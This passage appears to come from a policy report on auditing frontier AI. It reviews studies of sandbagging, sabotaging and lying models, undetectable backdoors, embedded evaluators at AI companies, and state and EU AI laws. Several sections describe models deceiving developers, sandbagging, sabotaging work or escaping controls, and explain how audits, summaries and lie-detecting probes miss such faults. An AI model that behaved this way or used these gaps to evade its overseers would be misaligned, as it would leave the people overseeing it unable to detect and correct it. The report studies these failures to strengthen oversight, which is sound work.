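Liu and Yang (2026) obtained a very different result in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. For example, some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, and others treated a known danger as protective. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient details and read the predictions. Liu and Yang asked it to list the model's problems without telling it that they had planted any, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72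 attempts.

Liu and Yang wrote a script specifically to detect the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, only slightly more than the open-ended search did. On two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description of what each network computed.

The difference is probably due to the models. An auditor can vary 25 facts systematically and build an accurate picture of how a model responds. The underestimated groups were also large, with 6% to 13% of patients in each. A language model accepts almost any text, so an audit may never reveal a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

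### Accusing sound models

A program could check 1,089 of GPT-6 Astra's reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass the check, while 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model. A regulator who relied on such an auditor would need time and access to check each report.

A game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows how badly a search for hidden faults can go. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models for another to examine. Two were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability on tests. The other three were harmless, although two of these had distracting quirks.

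In the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could question the models and examine their activations but not train them, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they judged fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two of the five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

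This was a hard test because the other team had designed the models to mislead the auditors. It was also more realistic than the 2025 game in that some of the models were sound. In 2025 the teams knew there was an objective to find and could keep looking until they found it. If 5% of models had a serious hidden fault, and auditors flagged 75% of those but also 20% of sound models, only about one in six flagged models would be faulty.

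### Evidence that disappears in a summary

Auditors with enough access may still miss a fault because of how they receive the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind test of Anthropic's own audits. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, summarised and scored each one, and then produced an overall report and average scores for each model.

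The overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also committed clear sabotage in individual conversations and said they intended to, and the summaries of those conversations almost always mentioned it. But the overall reports left it out, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved occasionally. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, read some of the highest-scoring conversations and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

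A regulator who received only the overall reports would have cleared two saboteurs, much as a drug reviewer who saw only the totals would have missed the six liver failures. Bowman needed access to the conversations, but he did not have to read them all because he could use the scores to decide where to start.

The test was easy in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The harmless models in the test also behaved unusually badly, so if the comparison had been with a model that Anthropic had released, all three saboteurs would have stood out from their averages alone.

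### Trading access for queries and computing power

These experiments differ in too many ways to show how much access helps on its own. Sarah Cen, one of those who had called black-box access the minimum, later worked with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho on a more systematic comparison. They varied three things together: access to the model, the number of queries, and the computing power available to analyse the results. If a company refuses to open its model, an auditor may be able to achieve the same accuracy with more queries and computing power.

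For each combination, Goyal and colleagues trained a probe, a neural network that uses whatever the auditor can see to answer one question about the model. They used the probe's size to represent computing power and ran each combination 64 times.

The first question was about fairness. In 1,650 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups:

gap = |average decision for group A − average decision for group B|

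Here a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the other resources. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's decisions, which a black-box auditor can already see. If the auditor compares 50 people in each group, chance can easily put the estimate of the gap out by 10 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, the typical error is about one point. A regulator investigating this kind of discrimination should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the model's weights.

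The second question was whether the developer had reported the model's real answer. For example, an auditor might ask about a loan applicant the model would reject, and the developer might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant it would accept. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe could not tell manipulated answers from honest ones, no matter how large it was or how many queries it had.

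Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Giving the probe the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and activations from the layer nearest the answer added another 0.06. Those from the middle layer added almost nothing, but those from the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because that layer retained more information about the applicant. The probe still averaged only about 0.69.

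Access was decisive here. But a zero-knowledge proof that the model gave this answer to this question would be even better, and it would reveal no activations.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

The third question was whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probes on conversations in which the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The scores below use the same scale and are averages across the four models.

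| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 100 conversations with activations from one layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 conversations without activations. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average. A company might therefore share one layer and keep the rest private without weakening the audit much, although scores for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving with deeper layers. A probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 conversations.

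The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar kind, a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer than it normally would. Probes on two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47 on those lies, no better than guessing.

More access sometimes made these results worse. For the lies under pressure, the probes did best with a summary of word probabilities and slightly worse once they had activations. With activations, training on more conversations also tended to lower the score on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the probes fit the lies they had trained on more closely. A probe 25 times as large raised the score by only 0.03 on average.

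A probe like this is a form of predicate-checking in which labelled examples, instead of a formula, define the predicate. Extra access made the probes better at detecting the property those examples defined, but did not reliably help with lies the examples didn't cover. As with a valid proof, a clean result gives little information about faults outside the predicate. It could even mislead a regulator who heard only that a lie detector with a score of 0.99 had found nothing.

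The auditing games come closer to open-ended search, because the players could follow whatever they noticed. But somebody had planted each fault, usually by training the model briefly on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make the faults easier to find than ones that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help in these games may not help with faults that arise naturally. In at least one natural case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and descriptions of its activations helped researchers find the training data responsible.

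### Faults that full access cannot reveal

A backdoor is a secret way to change a model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of model, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

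*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that this secrecy has limits. If an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, an auditor with white-box access can work out what triggers it, using no more labelled examples than the attacker needed. But the auditor first needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the result does not provide a way to discover that a backdoor exists.

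Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a defence that relies on proofs instead of inspection. To plant their backdoor, a developer follows the declared training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. An auditor could supply those numbers and require a proof that the developer had trained the model with them, which would rule out this backdoor even though no inspector could find it. The developer would need considerably more computation than training alone requires, and the defence works only if the auditor and developer have agreed on a standard training procedure.

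## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

A model's weights do not show how its developer uses it, including which passwords the company has given its AI agents and whether anyone reads the warnings from its monitoring software. Outside tests have rarely covered this, because testers have usually sent questions over the internet to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because its causes arose much earlier in development.

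In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks. It points out that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, and that every American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Those inspectors, like bank examiners, work for the government or under its authority, whereas embedded evaluators work for private organisations and have so far entered AI companies only by invitation.

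### What evaluators can see

Suppose a company says that software monitors everything its AI agents do and that staff promptly review every warning. Charnock and colleagues describe three ways to check such a claim. Evaluators can read documents, such as incident logs and the company's own tests of the software. They can question staff, attend meetings and follow internal messages. They can also test the live system, for instance by having an agent attempt something forbidden but harmless to see whether a warning appears. Questioning staff can reveal problems that the documents don't show. For example, the logs may show that staff closed every warning within an hour, but the engineer on night duty may explain that she closes most of them unread.

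Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start by examining how a company monitors its own AI agents, how it restricts their access, and whether its models pursue unintended aims. The company would grant requests for further information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. This default is important for finding unanticipated problems, because evaluators cannot know beforehand which records they will need to investigate them.

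Companies worry about what evaluators may learn by accident, such as a trade secret overheard in a corridor. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, company laptops, activity logs, legal review of notes, and keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work. Several of these measures also make evaluators less likely to discover a danger by chance, since someone who never leaves the review room will not overhear an engineer complaining that a safeguard is broken. Restricting what evaluators can take away hinders their work less than restricting what they can see. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a ban on copies leaving the building could make companies more willing to allow broad access inside it.

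### How long they stay and who controls the findings

A fixed visit is easy to plan, but a deadline discourages evaluators from investigating unexpected results. A flexible visit can continue until they have enough evidence. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because AI companies change their models and safeguards so often that findings quickly go out of date.

It also matters who decides when a review takes place. A company that can choose the date may wait until it expects good results. A regular schedule gives the company time to tidy up before each review, and reviews triggered by certain events depend on the company to report those events. Nuclear and food inspectors avoid these problems by visiting unannounced, but AI companies may need time to vet evaluators and set up their access. Evaluators permanently stationed at the company need no invitation, but they may grow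 too friendly with the staff.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. They also discuss a possible concession to reluctant companies, an exit clause that would let the company block the findings but still let the public know that a review took place. By the unravelling argument, a regulator should treat a blocked report as bad news because it knows the report exists. The inference is weaker if companies also block reports for innocent reasons, such as to avoid revealing a security hole they haven't fixed yet.

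Serious findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if the response was inadequate. Charnock and colleagues would add a government body as the practice matures. They acknowledge that companies may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can report them to the government.

### Six days at OpenAI

The research organisation METR carried out the earliest embedded assessments. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, it found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The next assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail, so it is the best available evidence of how such access works in practice.

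Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These included which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, and the order of events. OpenAI proposed one of the questions, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour, and also chose the dates to be covered. The agreement left out four things a regulator would probably want to know: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

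The evaluators could not query the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the evaluators could not test an explanation of the model's behaviour by putting the model in a similar situation again. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, although they could request more, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

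OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. During a second visit in early August, OpenAI explained that it had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for reconstructing an intrusion, but they are a poor guide to what else happened or how common anything was. If a bank gave inspectors only the emails containing the word "fraud", the inspectors would miss the employees who called it "our arrangement". The search terms work as a test that the company applies to each transcript before the evaluators see any of them.

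The evaluators pointed out gaps in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search meant to find all the relevant agents. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts, so until the last two days the evaluators had been working with roughly a fifth of the material. METR writes that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. If the investigation had ended as planned, the published account would have been based on the smaller first set.

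To check whether the larger set was complete, the evaluators picked 100 entries at random from a separate log and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity in that log. Comparing the two records is a good test, but both came from OpenAI. The evaluators noticed no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, and OpenAI assured them that nobody had.

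OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The evaluators' private report contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the evaluators' conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This helps readers who cannot see the missing passages, but the conclusions concern only the seven agreed questions. A passage that had no bearing on those might still have mattered to a regulator with a different question.

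METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praises OpenAI for answering questions openly, sharing more data on request and bringing in outsiders during its own inquiry. The record supports much of this praise, since OpenAI twice invited the evaluators back and gave them material that improved the report. But much depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the evaluators had no right to a second visit or to a larger set of transcripts.

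### When AI analysts do the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read three or four transcripts of that length out of 1,300.

The evaluators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched for patterns and picked out passages for the evaluators to inspect. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in free computing credit from the company. OpenAI also raised the evaluators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit.

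These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. METR says they were often unreliable and had much worse judgment than human researchers. They made mistakes that the evaluators did not catch for some time, and METR expects that others remain. Their reports were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. One automated search found 96 instances of a particular behaviour but missed several others that the evaluators knew of.

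GPT-5.6 Sol had also produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, so it was partly analysing its own conduct. This raised a question about independence that better accuracy would not settle. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the model favoured itself, but a model may miss the same things when analysing a transcript as it did when producing it. Running a different company's model on a sample of the same transcripts could test this, if the developer allowed a competitor's model to read them.

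METR's staff spot-checked the analysts' work, but checking the passages an analyst selected cannot reveal what the analyst left out. An analyst told to answer seven questions may omit anything unrelated to them, however alarming. The overall reports in Anthropic's blind test left out sabotage in much the same way. A regulator who receives an evaluator's report should therefore ask how many unselected records a person read and how that person chose them.

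### Promises in September, pilots in November

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

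More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, published as AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same level of access as a company's highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, protection from retaliation, and direct communication with the board. They also said embedding should add to other forms of oversight, not replace them. Some signatories work for organisations that carry out these assessments, so they have an interest in the practice spreading, but several of the conditions would also restrict those organisations.

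OpenAI announced its first group of embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models. The terms for two of them can be compared with those of the summer investigation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's project, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms.

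| | METR and Redwood, July and August | Apollo Research pilot | Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Seven questions about one incident | Four areas where models might subvert their developer's control | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results about models used only inside the company |

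Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A regulator who reads that OpenAI withheld certain records will then know which records to ask about.

Apollo's team faces restrictions on whom it can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about her own manager might well stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees,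 and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. He is right, judging by the published terms. The pilots are still considerably better than sending questions to a finished model, because the evaluators can examine training records and earlier versions of the models.

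### Testing a claim or following a lead

Apollo proposes to organise embedded assessments around statements by the developer. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it describes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it:

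- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

These claims are much broader than the predicates in a zero-knowledge proof. No program can determine whether training rewarded subversion, so the evaluators have to decide what would count as evidence, and they can discover forms of subversion that nobody had described. The design also produces a definite answer, because a single clear example disproves a developer's claim that a model never attempted subversion.

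Finding no example is much weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model's internal use and find no attempts. The true rate could still plausibly be one in a thousand. If the company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, that rate would mean 1,000 attempts a month. The evaluators could say they had failed to falsify the claim, but the company would be misleading people if it announced that the evaluators had verified it.

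The claim being tested also affects which problems evaluators look for. A team testing for subversion has little reason to examine whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or whether managers ignore staff who raise concerns. If the developer helps word the claims, it can leave out a weakness it knows about. Apollo argues that every developer must be able to make the same four claims, which would reduce this danger and make companies easier to compare. But a common list is predictable, and developers may concentrate on meeting it.

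METR's new assignment at OpenAI is closer to open-ended inspection. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments based on what it finds. But OpenAI chose the run and must agree to the access. A problem in a smaller run would be outside the assignment.

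The results of open-ended testing are hard to compare between companies, and if a report mentions no problem in some area, the evaluators may simply not have looked there. OpenAI has described its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended too, because the teams applied their own methods. But they mostly tested early versions of models before release, and choosing their own methods is of limited use to testers who cannot see the systems around the model.

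Fixed claims and an open mandate work well together, because the claims make evaluators cover the dangers experts already fear and the mandate lets them follow up anything else. An agreement could reserve part of the evaluators' time, say a quarter, for questions not on any list, and require them to report how they used it. Otherwise the claims will probably take up all their time, much as lists of priorities do for bank examiners.

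### What a regulator learns from the report alone

An evaluator who can choose what to examine may exercise real judgment. A regulator who receives only the resulting report is judging the evaluator's account, and the evaluator has already made many of the judgments about the evidence. The regulator can notice only what the evaluator noticed, thought worth including and had permission to publish.

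The report is still far more useful than the company's own summary because it lets a regulator compare the company's account with one by people who have seen the evidence and do not work for the company. The report can also raise subjects that officials had not considered. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of new models led to calls for new regulation.

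Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious fault, and that evaluators would find it 60% of the time. If they report everything they find and raise no false alarms, a clean report reduces the chance of a fault to about 9%. If they leave out half of the faults they find, a clean report reduces it only to about 15%. A mandate that excludes half of the possible faults has the same effect. The regulator can allow for a narrow mandate by reading its terms, but the terms won't show whether an evaluator has left out findings.

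Following up on a report is even harder. Suppose evaluators report that a company's monitoring software caught 97 of 100 test attacks, and an official wants to know whether the other three had something in common. The evaluators may have already left, leaving their notes at the company under a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses to answer, the official has no evidence to settle the question. She may also struggle to act on a finding that the company disputes, because she cannot produce the records behind it.

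The official in *Morgan* could send subordinates back to look again, but embedded evaluators have no duty to do this for a regulator. Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings. The committee has authority over the company, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the agreement gives no government body the same right.

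Delegation would be much safer if the regulator helped direct it. The regulator could approve the evaluators, add its own questions, receive the unredacted report and question the people who wrote it. The company could also commit to the evaluators' notes, so that an official with the legal power to do so could open them later. The Portuguese central bank's use of the banks' own auditors in 2013 shows that this kind of direction can work.

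Companies have reason to resist embedded evaluators, because a court could order them to hand over the evaluators' written findings. Charnock and colleagues mention a court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A company that fears a similar order may stop evaluators from writing down their worst findings, or refuse to host them. While embedded assessments are voluntary, companies that accept them take on legal risks that less open competitors avoid. A legal duty on every large developer to accept them would remove that disadvantage, which is one argument for the statutory audits that some governments are introducing.

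### Payment, friendship and the next invitation

The open letter's signatories want evaluators that are not owned by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, and Transluce will take none for its pilot, but both rely on OpenAI for computing power. This support goes to analysis rather than salaries, so it gives the evaluators little personal reason to be lenient. But it lets OpenAI influence how much of the evidence they can examine. A public fund or a levy on all developers could pay for the computing instead.

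Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information*, a technology publication, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should give it less weight as independent evidence.

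Evaluators may also soften their findings without being paid to, because they want the company to invite them back. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also commented on more than redactions, and the evaluators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

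METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and its openness lets readers take into account the pressure to protect its relationship with the company. Its concern was legitimate, since a company that regrets inviting evaluators can decline to invite them again, and the public then learns less. But the pressure exists only because the company can refuse access, so an evaluator with a legal right of access would have less need to protect the relationship.

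Other professions limit such pressure by restricting career moves. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for evaluators, rotation between companies, disclosure of conflicts, and review of the findings by colleagues who do not work at the company. Apollo Research already bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. With rotation, a newcomer must spend weeks learning systems that her predecessor already understood. Strict rules on past employment would also exclude many of the people who understand these systems best.

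The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than conflicts of interest. Apollo plans to have six people work full time for four months, which is about 4,000 hours. The Portuguese bank inspections took 153,000 hours, though the tasks are very different. AI analysts can do some of the work, but METR's experience suggests that they also create a lot of material for people to check. While evaluators are working at one company, they also can't test models at another.

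Few organisations can do this work now, and one of them, METR, has already assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time. When American drug regulators doubted one reviewer's reading of the rosiglitazone trial, they were able to have a university group judge the same records again. An AI regulator who doubted an embedded evaluator's report would have few other teams to ask, and would need the company's permission to send one in.

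## What frontier AI laws and bills let governments see

Officials need legal authority to inspect an AI company without its consent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. Members of the US Congress and the Hungarian government have proposed stronger ones. These laws and proposals range from requiring companies to publish their own safety plans to stationing government evaluators on their premises.

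| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What reaches the government |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus the results of a yearly independent audit |
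| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents on demand, and access to the model itself |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | Evaluations of models and, in one draft, evaluators inside companies |
| Hungary's proposal to the EU | Discussion paper | EU experts who take part in development and testing |

### What California's officials receive

SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that the framework must include the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, the company's safeguards and its internal governance.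 Developers also publish a report on each new frontier model. All these documents are public, so they give the state no information that others can't get.

The state also receives some reports privately. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and the Hugging Face break-in arose during internal testing. The Center for AI Safety says developers share the assessments every three months, but the statute requires only a summary and lets the developer set another reasonable schedule.

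Suppose a company reports in its summary that its AI agents carried out two million internal tasks, that monitoring software flagged 40 attempts to exceed their permissions, and that staff judged the risk to be low. An official might wonder whether the 40 attempts had anything in common. SB 53 gives her no right to see the records, or even the full assessment. She can ask the company for them, but it may decline. If the attorney general sues over a suspected violation, the lawsuit may force the company to produce documents, but an odd pattern in a summary is not itself a violation.

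SB 53 also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, which makes the summaries more trustworthy. But an official may still miss an omission, as with drug companies' reports.

### Which incidents a company must report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. The report might be only a page long. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its required contents, including the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model.

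The definition of an incident is narrow. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. New York adopted similar wording, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes a further category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

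The exclusion for tests has a sensible purpose, because developers routinely provoke deception in tests and officials could not read a report on every case. But the other conditions leave out events that a regulator would want to hear about. Assuming the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls, the test was not designed to provoke such deception, and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

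Under a threshold based on injury, officials also learn little from near misses. Suppose AI agents at the large developers escape their controls a combined 100 times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 200 chance of injuring someone. The chance of at least one injury in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. In about six years out of ten, the state would receive no injury reports, and officials could wrongly conclude that the controls were working.

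California can also get information from people other than the company's management. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Whistle-blowers are the state's most promising source on unanticipated problems because they can describe problems that no form covers, but this depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to risk a career.

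### New York puts AI beside its bank supervisors

DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar, apart from Illinois's audits. All three require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

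New York differs from California in who receives incident reports and how soon. Developers in New York have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of asking questions while logs still exist and staff remember what happened. It also gives the company less time to work out what went wrong, so early reports will contain more mistakes.

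The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. According to Government Technology, the office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. It can also write rules to implement the act. These powers give New York more room than California to follow up, because an office that keeps receiving uninformative reports could try to require better ones. But the office can only fill in the details of the act, and it doesn't have bank examiners' right to enter a company and read its files.

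### Illinois audits companies against their own promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law requires an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

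The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a guide to the law by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

An audit of this kind can expose broken promises, but the company itself writes those promises. If a framework says that staff will close every monitoring warning within an hour, an engineer who closes them all unread helps the company pass. A framework that promised careful review would give the auditor more to judge. The law could therefore reward vague or modest promises, because an ambitious company gives its auditor more grounds to fail it.

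The law limits this problem by requiring frameworks to cover particular subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from internal use, so a developer cannot leave out an awkward one (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to Skadden, developers must also describe how they make sure that staff follow the framework. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can compare a weak one with a competitor's stronger one. However, no official sets the standard that a company has to meet.

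An auditor with good access might find a danger that the framework doesn't cover. SB 315 includes rules on what auditors may see and how long records must be kept, but a compliance report would not naturally include such a finding. A useful amendment would require auditors to tell the state about any serious danger they notice, whether or not it breaches the framework.

Illinois officials also face limits on what they can disclose. They will publish a report with aggregated information about incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the report may not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also lets the state accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules in place of its own. If Congress required an audit and sent the results only to federal agencies, Illinois might see less than it does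 under its own law.

### Documents, models and remedies in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives officials the right to demand evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most chatbots.

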